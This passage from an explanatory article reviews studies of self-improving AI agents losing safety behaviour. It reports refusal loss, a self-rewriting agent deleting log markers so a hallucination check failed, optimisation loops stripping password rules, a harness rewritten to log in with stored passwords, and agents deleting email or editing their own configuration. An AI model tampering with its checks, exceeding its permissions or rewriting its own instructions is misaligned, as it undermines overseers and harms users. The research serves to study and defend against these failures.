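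Shao and colleagues found a much larger loss in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99 to 54 per cent after three rounds of drawing lessons from 50 ordinary software problems. The attack success rate rose by less, from under 1 to 21 per cent, because much of the code the agent now wrote did not count as a successful attack. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 67 per cent.

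These losses have a similar cause to forgetting, because the harmless tasks gave the agent no occasion to refuse, even though they did not reward unsafe behaviour. "Forgetting" is not quite the right word, though, since the weights never changed and the agent is the same as before without its notes.

### When breaking a rule pays

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied agents that were trained to follow a rule and then found that breaking it was rewarded. In one experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the resulting payoffs.

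The untrained agents colluded 77 per cent of the time when success required four colluders. Training against collusion cut this to 57 or 36 per cent, depending on the method. When success required only two or four colluders, the improvement faded over the three rounds because early successes led other agents to collude. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

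When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same trained agents therefore abandoned the rule or followed it more strictly, depending on how much reward collusion brought. This is the expected result of selection, and it means that feedback can also strengthen a safeguard.

A second experiment by Han and colleagues is a weaker example of selection. Agents could solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth the extra 0.5 penalty only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 points on an easy one.

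One version of Qwen3-4B had been trained with rewards for using the tool. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on 17 per cent of hard problems, down from 57 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 45 per cent. By these figures, it avoided about 0.20 in tool-use penalties per hard problem but lost 0.70 in reward through wrong answers. Using the tool less had raised the agent's reward on easy problems, but it carried this habit over to hard ones, where it lowered its reward.

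Training was more effective in a bargaining game where each agent was assigned to argue for a higher or a lower value. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly drifted from their assigned side, but a trained version rarely did. The runs in all three experiments were short, and none of the rules was about refusing to cause harm.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent that remembered its customer ratings stopped following a rule that protected the company. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. This also looks like selection, because the change followed a reward for breaking the rule, although each measurement used only ten test queries.

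### Rewriting workflows and code

AFlow automatically searches for better ways to combine calls to a language model. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B. The best design generated three answers and combined them, usually favouring the most detailed. It refused 5.6 per cent of requests for malware, compared with 36.3 per cent for a single answer.

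Making three attempts at a request can weaken a safeguard if the system picks any answer over a refusal, because it then refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, the system refuses 0.363³ = 4.8 per cent of the time. Real attempts at the same request tend to give the same result, which would keep the refusal rate higher, so something else in the new design probably contributed to the drop. The search never tested a harmful request, but it found a design that picks fuller answers and so tends to pass over refusals.

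A system that edits its own code has gamed a check. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent and had it write new versions of itself for 80 rounds. The agent changed its tools and working procedures, while the language model inside it stayed fixed. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The process discarded versions that could no longer edit code, which protected the agent's ability to change itself but not its other behaviour.

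In a separate experiment, the agent's task was to stop hallucinating tool use, which means reporting that it had run a tool when it had not. An automatic check relied on markers in the agent's logs that indicated tool use. One version of the agent removed the code that logged these markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check could no longer detect the hallucinations, so that version scored well without solving the problem. Because the system records every change, the researchers could trace the score to the deletion.

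Another version scored 1.67 without tampering, so tampering wasn't necessary for progress. Tampering was more common when the agent could see the checking functions, but the agent didn't need access to them, because it could edit the logs they depended on. Zhang and colleagues describe too few cases to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

### Would the agent have failed anyway?

An agent that behaves badly after rewriting itself might have done so without the rewrite. Shao and colleagues, for example, found that agents which built and reused their own tools did so unsafely in 65.5 per cent of trials. They did not compare these agents with ones that built no tools, so the figure doesn't measure any loss of safety behaviour.

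Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built *SEABENCH*, a test of personal assistants, to make that comparison. They created a fictional user with 89 files of emails, calendars, finances and health records. An assistant first did ordinary tasks and updated itself in response to feedback. It could change one part of its harness: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then stopped it from updating and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely but might handle badly if it applied its new habits too widely. A copy that had never updated itself did the same tasks. If only the updated assistant failed, a language model judged whether one of the assistant's updates had caused the failure.

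In the main results, the updated assistants had safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, and the unchanged copies had none. The zero is a result of the method, because the researchers rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the updated assistant would fail and the unchanged copy would pass. The results show that such failures exist, but not that they are common.

Counting every version tried is more informative. Updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), while unchanged copies failed 833 (24 per cent). Only the updated assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged copy failed in 242. Self-evolution raised the number of failures by about a third, but even this estimate may be too high because the rewriting targeted the updated assistant's weaknesses.

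The updated assistants did complete more of the test tasks in the main results, 47 per cent compared with 36 per cent for the unchanged copies. But they received feedback only on whether they had completed a task, not on whether they had done so safely. SEABench therefore cannot distinguish whether the assistants lost a safeguard because it hindered task completion or because they carelessly extended a useful habit. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

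Assistants failed 56 per cent of the main tests when their tools and skills changed, compared with 39 per cent for standing instructions and 37 per cent for memory. Failure rates also varied by model; with changes to memory, Kimi K2.5 failed 70 per cent of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 19 per cent. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the results, including its own. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison lets them attribute failures to self-evolution as a whole but not to a particular update, which would require comparing two assistants that differ in only one update.

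They also tried to catch failures by monitoring Kimi K2.5's written reasoning before the model acted. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of failures from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those from tools and skills. An assistant's reasoning about using a tool can be harmless even when the tool itself is faulty.

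## How can every change pass its test while protection is lost?

A test measures only how a system behaves now, so every change can pass its test while protection is lost. Deleting a backup safeguard may have no visible effect until another safeguard fails, and a passing result goes out of date when the rules change. Two studies from October 2026 show these problems in AI agents that rewrite themselves. In one, agents lost overlapping safeguards with almost no increase in measured harm. In the other, programs that had passed every test became unsafe when the rules changed, and some systems kept running them even though a correct one was in storage.

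### Deleting a rule that has a backup

Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, So and colleagues measured how often the note-keeping agent described earlier misused another user's password under each of the 16 combinations of its four rules: the owner label on each note, the login check before use, the account check afterwards and the general ban on using other people's logins.

| Rules in place | Misuse |
|---|---|
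| All four | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% |
| Login check only | 0.8% |
| General ban only | 17% |
| Account check only | 42% |
| General ban and account check | 5.8% |
| None | 69% |

A set of rules counts as protected if misuse is at most 5 per cent. The full set has a margin of 2, because removing two rules, the owner label and the login check, raises misuse to 5.8 per cent. This is so close to the threshold that the true margin could be 3.

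Either the owner label or the login check is enough to protect DeepSeek, so deleting one of them changes almost nothing while the other remains. So and colleagues call a deletion masked if the agent is protected both before and after it. A masked deletion can cause new harm on at most 5 per cent of tasks, because the new version does harm on at most 5 per cent of tasks in total.

A test with four trap tasks, each containing somebody else's password, would therefore detect a masked deletion at most 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 per cent of the time. In practice, deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm on 1.6 per cent of traps, so four traps would reveal the harm about 6 per cent of the time. Deletions that left it unprotected caused new harm on 42 per cent of traps, so four traps would reveal the harm about 89 per cent of the time. The test would usually catch the last deletion but miss most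 of the earlier ones that made the last one dangerous.

### Lucky passes and real gains

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops, most of them lasting eight generations. In 393 of them, the proposed change in each generation was to delete a randomly chosen rule from those that remained. An acceptance gate then compared the old and new versions, usually on 40 tasks, about four of which were traps.

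If the gate scores only task success, the outcome depends on how much the deletion helps and how noisy the comparison is. Let g be the average gain in success per task, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and n the number of tasks. The measured average gain then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the true gain is

z = g√n/σ

standard deviations above zero.

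A simple gate accepts any version that solves more tasks than the old one. The probability that it accepts the deletion is about Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below z. A significance test at the 5 per cent level requires a measured gain of at least 1.645 standard deviations, which So and colleagues write as z_α, so the probability that it accepts the deletion is about Φ(z − z_α).

| z | Simple gate accepts | Significance test accepts |
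|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

When z is near zero, the rule barely reduces performance, and whether it gets deleted depends on chance. This is what So and colleagues call drift, a term from population genetics. When z is large, deleting the rule really does improve performance, which they call selection. A significance test protects against drift but offers little protection against selection, because it is designed to let real gains through.

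The password rules barely reduced task performance, with z never above 1.1. The simple gate accepted 48 per cent of proposed deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected, four of them with no rules left. It also accepted 36 per cent of edits that changed nothing, so many of its decisions were due to chance. The final agents solved 36 per cent of new tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the original, so the loops lost their safeguards without solving more tasks. The significance test accepted only 4 per cent of deletions, and none of its six loops ended unprotected.

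The test achieved this by rejecting nearly every edit. It would have accepted an edit that raised success by 7.5 percentage points only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the simple gate. Its protection also weakens over time, because each generation gives another edit the chance to pass by luck. In a simulation based on the measured acceptance rates, the chance of losing protection was 19 per cent after 64 generations and 77 per cent after 200.

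In the second environment, a simulated operations service, the agent had to clear out old files and locks. In the trap tasks, its notes suggested a shortcut that would also delete something still in use. For DeepSeek, asking the owner before deleting was the only one of the four rules that was enough by itself. When the agent had three steps per task, following all four rules left it too little time, and it solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 100 per cent without the rules.

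Seven of 12 loops with the significance test now ended unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 with the simple gate. With four steps, the rules usually didn't hurt performance, and only two loops with the significance test and five with the simple gate ended unprotected. In both of those significance-test loops, the old version had done unexpectedly badly on the batch where the loop dropped the rule about asking the owner.

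### Why more data made it worse

To control how much asking lowered the agent's success, So and colleagues gave the agent four steps but had the owner fail to answer on some tasks. When this lowered success by 15 percentage points, all six loops that used the significance test with 40 tasks lost their protection, while all six with 20 tasks kept it.

The test ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. It then calculates how likely the remaining results would be if each version had an equal chance of winning each task. If the new version wins all the remaining tasks, four wins have a probability of 1/2⁴, or 6.25 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit. Five wins have a probability of 3.1 per cent, so the gate accepts the deletion.

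Suppose dropping the rule never loses a task and wins a fixed share of tasks. The deletion is accepted if it wins at least five, and the chance of that is as follows.

| Tasks in the batch | Rule costs 3.3 points | Rule costs 8.3 points | Rule costs 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.1% | 2% | 17% |
| 40 | 1% | 24% | 74% |
| 120 | 37% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the rule lowers the score by 15 points, the new version wins three tasks on average in a batch of 20, which is too few to pass, but six in a batch of 40, which is enough. The larger batch provides real evidence that the agent performs better without the rule. But because the gate doesn't score harm, the extra tasks add no evidence for keeping it. Hu and Tang's experiments showed that a larger test set helps prevent lucky passes, but here it also made the gate able to remove safeguards that lower the score by less.

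Before running the loops, So and colleagues predicted this pattern using a simulator fitted to earlier results. They expected about two of the six 20-task loops to fail, so it was partly luck that none did. With 120 tasks, five of six loops lost their protection at each penalty, 3.3 and 8.3 points. With 40 tasks, none lost it at 3.3 points and one did at 8.3.

The 120-task result is weaker evidence than it looks. Those batches came from a pool of only 60 tasks, so they included repeats, which the test treated as new evidence. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

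### What a harm audit can miss

One way to improve the gate is to check for harm as well as success. In a test by So and colleagues, the gate rejected a deletion if any trap in the batch showed new harm. For the agent with the passwords, it detected new harm in 14 of 18 deletions that would have left the agent unprotected, but in only two of 29 masked ones. One of its six loops ended unprotected.

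A much larger audit, with 120 trap runs for each new version, kept all six loops protected. But five of the six final agents had a margin of only 1, so losing one more rule would have left them unprotected. The audit measured current misuse accurately but couldn't measure how much there would be if another rule failed.

Putting a price on harm has the same limitation. The researchers recalculated the gate's past decisions using the score

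gain in success − λ × increase in harm.

For the password agent, raising λ from 0 to 20 cut the acceptance rate for deletions that exposed it from 42 to 17 per cent, but the rate for masked deletions only fell from 57 to 56 per cent. However large λ is, it has no effect when the batch contains no new harm.

The same applies to checks that compare an edited safeguard's behaviour with a reference. *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) proposed such checks, called semantic floors, which can catch a safeguard that is still present but no longer works. According to So and colleagues, however, a masked deletion passes them because the agent as a whole still behaves safely. When they simulated a rule that required only that the agent behave safely at present, the agent never became unprotected, but its margin settled at 1.

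When safeguards don't overlap, a large audit works much better. In a version of the operations service built by So and colleagues, exactly one rule blocked each kind of trap. The 120-run audit rejected all 23 deletions that the simple gate had accepted and kept every rule in all six loops. An audit can therefore protect a safeguard whose absence causes harm straight away.

### What happens when the model changes

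The lost rules mattered when So and colleagues gave the finished harnesses to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. One loop had deleted the account check, the owner label and the general ban one at a time, and no new harm had appeared after any of the deletions. With only the login check left, DeepSeek misused a password in 2.5 per cent of runs and Qwen3-30B in 57.5 per cent.

Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner label. It misused passwords in two of 200 runs when the label and at least one other rule remained, in nine of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without it. The login check could fully replace the label for DeepSeek, but it was almost useless by itself for Qwen3-30B. Whether a rule has a backup can therefore depend on which model reads the text.

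This is the study's clearest evidence that a thin margin can lead to harm, but it comes from a model that solves only about 5 per cent of ordinary tasks in this environment, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, harnesses from the less strict gates caused only about 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the significance test. These comparisons leave out harnesses that were already unsafe with DeepSeek. The study also assumes that an operator changes the model without retesting the harness, and does not estimate how often that happens.

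### When nobody plants the deletion

The researchers planted the deletions in 393 of the 411 loops, so those loops show how gates respond to attempts to remove safeguards, but not how often an optimizer would try. In the other 18, DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely, in most cases under instructions to make it cheaper to run. It seldom deleted a rule outright and more often weakened one, for example by asking for the account check only if the agent was already unsure who owned the login. When the weakened check was the only rule, misuse was 63 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the original wording.

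Seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. Together, the ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points, though with large uncertainty. So and colleagues had predicted a gain of at most 3 points, so the reward for trimming these rules was probably greater than they expected.

They also ran GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts, three times unmodified. GEPA scored versions only on task success and kept a new one if it beat its parent on four tasks. The best version gained up to 22 percentage points on the tasks used to choose it. On new tasks, the three final versions solved 35, 42.5 and 45 per cent, while the original solved 40 per cent.

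All three harnesses kept the safety rules word for word and led to no misuse with DeepSeek. But two had turned the template for the agent's notes into an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused passwords in two of 40 runs under one of these harnesses and five of 40 under the other, compared with none of 80 under the original. An AI judge looking for weakened safeguards had correctly marked every rule in both harnesses as intact. Three harnesses and seven cases of misuse are enough to show that the problem can arise without planted deletions, but too few to usefully estimate how often it does.

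Many written safeguards may also be unnecessary for a strong model. When So and colleagues removed a rule requiring a customer-service agent to get confirmation before changing a customer's records, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. No gate could detect the loss of such a rule, and the loss would be harmless until the operator switched to a model that didn't ask.

The researchers registered 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. They had predicted that selection would occur with the password rules, and developed their account of drift after that prediction failed on new data. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven came out as predicted. None of the misses reversed those claims, but two showed that gates which test for harm protected less than expected.

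### Two remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing the safety text. In four free-rewriting loops, So and colleagues restored the original safety text before testing each proposal. The final agents solved 72.5 per cent of new tasks, more than the agents from free-rewriting loops with any other gate. The misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9 per cent with Qwen3-30B.

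Freezing works only if engineers know which text matters. One of these agents gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. In the three-step operations service, the researchers froze only the rule about asking the owner. All six loops stayed protected and solved 95 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 100 per cent under the simple gate. But the researchers already knew which rule to freeze from testing all 16 combinations.

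The other remedy is to test each proposed version with each remaining rule removed in turn. The gate accepts the version only if misuse stays at or below 5 per cent in every test. If those measurements are right, no single deletion can expose the agent, so its margin is at least 2.

| Gate, with the password rules | Loops ending unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
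|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gate | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Rejects new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Each rule removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The average margin from the removal tests was below 2 because the measurements were noisy. Each test used 30 runs and allowed one case of misuse. A version with a true misuse rate of 10 per cent would pass 18 per cent of the time. The significance test did best in this table, but only because keeping the password rules had almost no downside.

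When rules interfered heavily with ordinary tasks, the removal tests still kept every loop protected, but the significance test did not. However, the final agents under the removal tests kept three of the four rules and solved 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 100 per cent under the simple gate. The removal tests also checked only whole rules, so they missed changes in wording. In all three free-rewriting loops that used them, the agent weakened its login check.

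### Safe changes that are unsafe together

Additions can cause a similar problem. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rules let a certain group use any stored bank account. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores a bank account. Either update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

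The researchers looked for such cases among updates that were safe and preserved task success when tested separately. On one benchmark, 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe together, compared with 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 on two others. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every pair within each set was safe. The updates came from several self-improvement methods combined in one test system, so these rates don't show how often a working agent would have the problem.

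The work of testing every combination grows quickly. An agent with ten versions each of its memory, prompts and tools has 1,300 combinations that draw on at least two of the three. The researchers instead checked each combination as the agent was about to use it. This cut the failure rate to 1.27 per cent or less and required checks on 20 to 34 per cent of actions.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a hypothetical sequence in which an agent loosens a test, gives a tool write permission, and then removes the approval step for that tool. No single edit in the sequence shows the full loss of control.

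### When the rules change after the test

An edit can also be safe when the gate accepts it and become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that carry out protected actions, such as reading private data. The rewrites were meant to reduce cost without allowing any unauthorised action or refusing a permitted one.

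In one task, a full permission check took 12 units, the action itself took 1, and checking whether a permission's version number had changed also took 1. Ten actions with a full check each time took 130 units. A program that makes one full check, saves the result and then checks only the version number can do the same work in 32. This is safe as long as every loss of permission changes the version number.

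After four rounds of rewriting, the researchers introduced delegated permissions, which depend on somebody else's permission. Withdrawing the original permission cancelled the delegated one but didn't change the delegated one's version number, so the shortcut kept reusing the saved answer even though the action was no longer allowed. In a second version of the experiment, a resource could become more restricted without a change to the user's permission.

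All the programs passed the full set of tests before the change. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 written by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often refused permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct, because they still made the full check.

In a separate experiment where the rules did not change, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were correct in all 792 cases. This record was therefore little indication of what would happen when an assumption behind a shortcut stopped being true.

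### Old scores and a correct program in storage

Many self-improving systems store earlier programs with their scores. Zhang and colleagues tested 48 such histories using OpenEvolve, an open-source search system, and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They introduced the new kinds of permission after the eighth edit. In 22 histories, the old scores kept an unsafe program in use until the hundredth edit, even though each of those archives contained a correct one.

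In one case, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. The archive already held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the system kept choosing the older program because it never rescored it. Writing better programs could not fix this while the invalid old score ranked above theirs.

The researchers then refreshed all the scores after the twentieth edit and let the search continue to the sixtieth. None of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on the updated tests, and all were fully correct. Without the refresh, 22 were unsafe and seven were fully correct.

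A separate set of tests with more complicated sequences of events still found three unsafe programs after the refresh, compared with 25 without it. One of the three saved a decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current. Refreshing the scores couldn't reveal this error because the updated tests didn't include the sequence that caused it.

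Which program the system rechecks also matters. In the 72 histories of the first experiment, rechecking only the program the language model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Rechecking the program about to run left none that were unsafe by the updated tests, even when the next edit started from an unsafe program. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* now lists stale archive scores among the warning signs for self-improving harnesses.

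### When every proposal fails

A program that is known to fail can keep running even when the scores are up to date. Many gates keep the current program unless a new one passes. This is sensible when the current program is safe, but if it fails its test and so does every proposal, the gate leaves it running.

Zhang and colleagues followed 198 histories in which the permission rules never changed. Once the full set of tests was in use, they found 346 cases where an unsafe program kept running. In every case, the current program and both proposals had failed, and the system had kept the current one. All but one of the cases came from Qwen3 Coder, and they traced back to only nine starting points, so the number doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

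The remedy is to decide in advance which program runs when nothing passes the test. In a direct comparison using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, returning to the original program worked in all 14 such cases, while keeping the current program worked in none. This result follows almost by definition, since the original program was known to be correct.

Going back to the last program that passed is less reliable if the rules have changed. Under the new permissions, 20 of 72 such programs were unsafe. Validated rollback tests stored programs under the current rules before choosing one, and pauses if none passes. In another experiment, a new requirement made every stored program invalid, including the original. All but one of the histories produced a correct replacement in one round, and the last took two. Pausing prevented the unsafe actions that the usual rule would have allowed in the meantime,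 but it also stopped permitted work.

Which program a model edits affects how quickly a system recovers. The researchers took 42 failed programs and had language models revise either the failed code or the original code, using the same test results. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models revised the failed code, compared with one when they revised the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder.

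### What safe improvement costs

In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared the savings from several approaches over 12 rounds. Each approach started from the same 288 correct programs. The ordinary approach used only half the tests in the first three rounds and all of them afterwards.

| Approach | Fully correct programs at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach, editing the current program | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
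| Ordinary approach, editing the original program | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the first round | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

The safer approaches saved about 17 percentage points less than the ordinary one, but some of the ordinary approach's savings came from skipping necessary checks. In the tasks that required a user's consent, 60 of the 61 changes that turned a safe program into an unsafe one also made it cheaper.

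These savings exclude the cost of testing. With testing included, validated rollback costs more than never changing the program if each version handles only one batch of work before being replaced, but about 35 per cent less if each version handles 100 batches.

The perfect results also depend on favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the tests were correct and, in most experiments, that a correct original program was available to return to. The programs were small, and the language models editing them did not change.

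The researchers also tried a more realistic setting, in which agents served airline and retail customers in conversation and rewrote their own workflows. In tests where a customer withdrew permission, the agents proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 before any rewriting and in 57 of 672 after six rounds, so rewriting did not make the problem more common.

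## What carries over from adaptive control to self-improving AI, and what does not?

Leakage, which stops a controller's gain from drifting, carries over best, because the penalty that keeps a language model close to an earlier copy of itself has the same form. Dead zones carry over as statistical tests. The mechanism that makes varied data necessary also carries over, but its formula does not. Projection works when code enforces the limit, but much less reliably when the limit is a written rule. The stability proofs don't carry over, because they assume a known kind of plant and a known range of safe settings. AI systems can also exploit errors in their own score and reason about their own limits.

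### The pull towards an earlier model

Suppose training pushes one parameter θ of a model with a constant force g, the slope of its score. A penalty on the squared distance from the starting value θ₀ pulls it back:

θ′ = g − σ(θ − θ₀).

This is leakage that pulls the parameter toward a chosen value instead of zero. The parameter stops where the two forces balance, at a distance g/σ from the start. With g = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, that distance is 2, however long training continues.

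The limit holds only while the anchor θ₀ stays fixed. If developers move the anchor to the current model after every round, each round adds another g/σ. With g/σ = 2, the parameter moves by 20 over ten rounds, even though the pull is equally strong throughout and no round moves it by more than 2.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, which they call the reference model, although it has nothing to do with the reference model in an adaptive controller. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its own answers have moved from the frozen copy's. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as anchoring the model to its starting point. The best trade-off between reward and penalty makes each answer's new probability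 proportional to

old probability × exp(reward/β).

If one answer earns ΔR more than another, the log-odds between them therefore shift by ΔR/β, which has the same form as g/σ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that the shifts add up. In theory, k rounds that each start from a fresh anchor have the same optimum as one round with the penalty cut to β/k.

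Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of a certain kind of harmful request, and the score is mistakenly 0.1 higher for complying than for refusing. With β = 0.04, training each round to its optimum gives these refusal rates.

| Rounds of training | Anchor fixed | Anchor moved after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 40% |
| 3 | 89% | 5% |

Even a fixed anchor can let a model move too far from it, just as leakage can keep a gain bounded but still too high. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a β of 0.04 lets the odds between two answers change by a factor of up to exp(25), or about 72 billion. To choose β, developers need to know how strongly the score could reward bad behaviour, much as control engineers need to know the largest disturbance.

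The penalty also acts only on behaviour that comes up in training. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), for instance, describes a training run that compares the two models' probabilities for each piece of text in the answers to its training prompts. If those prompts are all harmless exercises, the penalty never directly measures a change in how the model handles harmful requests. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a penalty that acted directly on the safety features to preserve refusals during self-training.

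### Keeping, dropping and moving the anchor

Training runs from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they keep the anchor. The run in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* kept a frozen reference with β = 0.04. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), from the same month, used no penalty and no reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped both because two models wouldn't fit in the memory of the available processors. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi kept it. Supporters of dropping it argue that the penalty unnecessarily holds models back when they learn long chains of reasoning.

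NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001) on distance from a reference model, and replaced the reference with the current model when progress stalled or results got worse. After the first reset, scores on validation tasks started rising again with the same training setup. But each reset also returns the measured distance to zero, so anyone monitoring it loses track of the total drift unless they keep the original model for comparison.

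*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse, although in theory a penalty that weak permits almost any final behaviour. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used the version of the model that had produced the latest answers as the anchor, and removing the penalty made errors increase during training when rewards were sparse. So a weak or moving anchor can keep individual updates from going wrong without limiting how far the model eventually drifts. A developer who sees stable training might easily assume that the anchor also limits drift.

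A weaker pull can also let useful behaviour deteriorate. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint and measured how often it misjudged when to stop. The rate of these errors rose from 2.4 per cent before training to 10.9 per cent with β = 0.05 and 23.5 per cent with β = 0.01. The success rate fell from 24.8 per cent to 15.0 and 9.4 per cent, respectively.

Moving the anchor doesn't always make the model worse. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts using one reward model, then graded the summaries with a separate one. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resetting the anchor raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62 to 78 per cent, but it made almost no difference for the larger of two Qwen models.

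The researchers also compared repeated resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed anchor at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. The training reward was similar at that point, but the separate grader's score was higher with resets. Their explanation is that longer training between resets leads the model to regions where the reward model is more accurate. The scores were for summaries, so they don't show what happens to safety behaviour that the reward pushes against.

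How much the penalty helps depends on how easily a model can game its score. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, with answers graded either by a fixed rule or by an AI judge that could see the right answer but sometimes gave high marks to wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy with a fixed rule | Accuracy with an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
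| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |

With a smaller model and the fixed rule, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52 to 44 per cent. A developer who tested the penalty only with a reliable score would therefore see mainly the loss of accuracy. Another possible protection is training that favours settings where small parameter changes barely affect the score, which reached 67.8 per cent with the AI judge and no penalty.

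A system can safely tune the strength of the pull if the right things stay fixed. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system for designing power converters, multiplies β at each step by

exp(α × (distance − target distance)).

β rises when the model moves too far from its frozen reference, and a better task score alone cannot lower it. People set the reference, the target distance and the range of β.

### Limits in code and rules in text

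Projection works as it does in a controller if a program outside the agent enforces the limit. Suppose a mail server requires the user to confirm each deletion. The agent cannot delete a message without confirmation, however it rewrites itself, as long as every deletion goes through the server and the agent cannot edit the server or fake the confirmation.

Writing "ask before deleting" in an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will ask. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident in which an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's email despite an instruction to confirm first. When the agent's working memory filled up, a process condensed the earlier text and dropped the instruction. Making the original instruction file read-only would not have prevented this, because nobody had changed the file.

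Write protection could have helped in another reported case, in which an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People took two weeks to notice the change in its behaviour. But the effect of a safety rule also depends on the model reading it and on the surrounding text, even if the rule's wording doesn't change. In a study by So and colleagues, edits elsewhere in a harness led a weaker model to misuse passwords.

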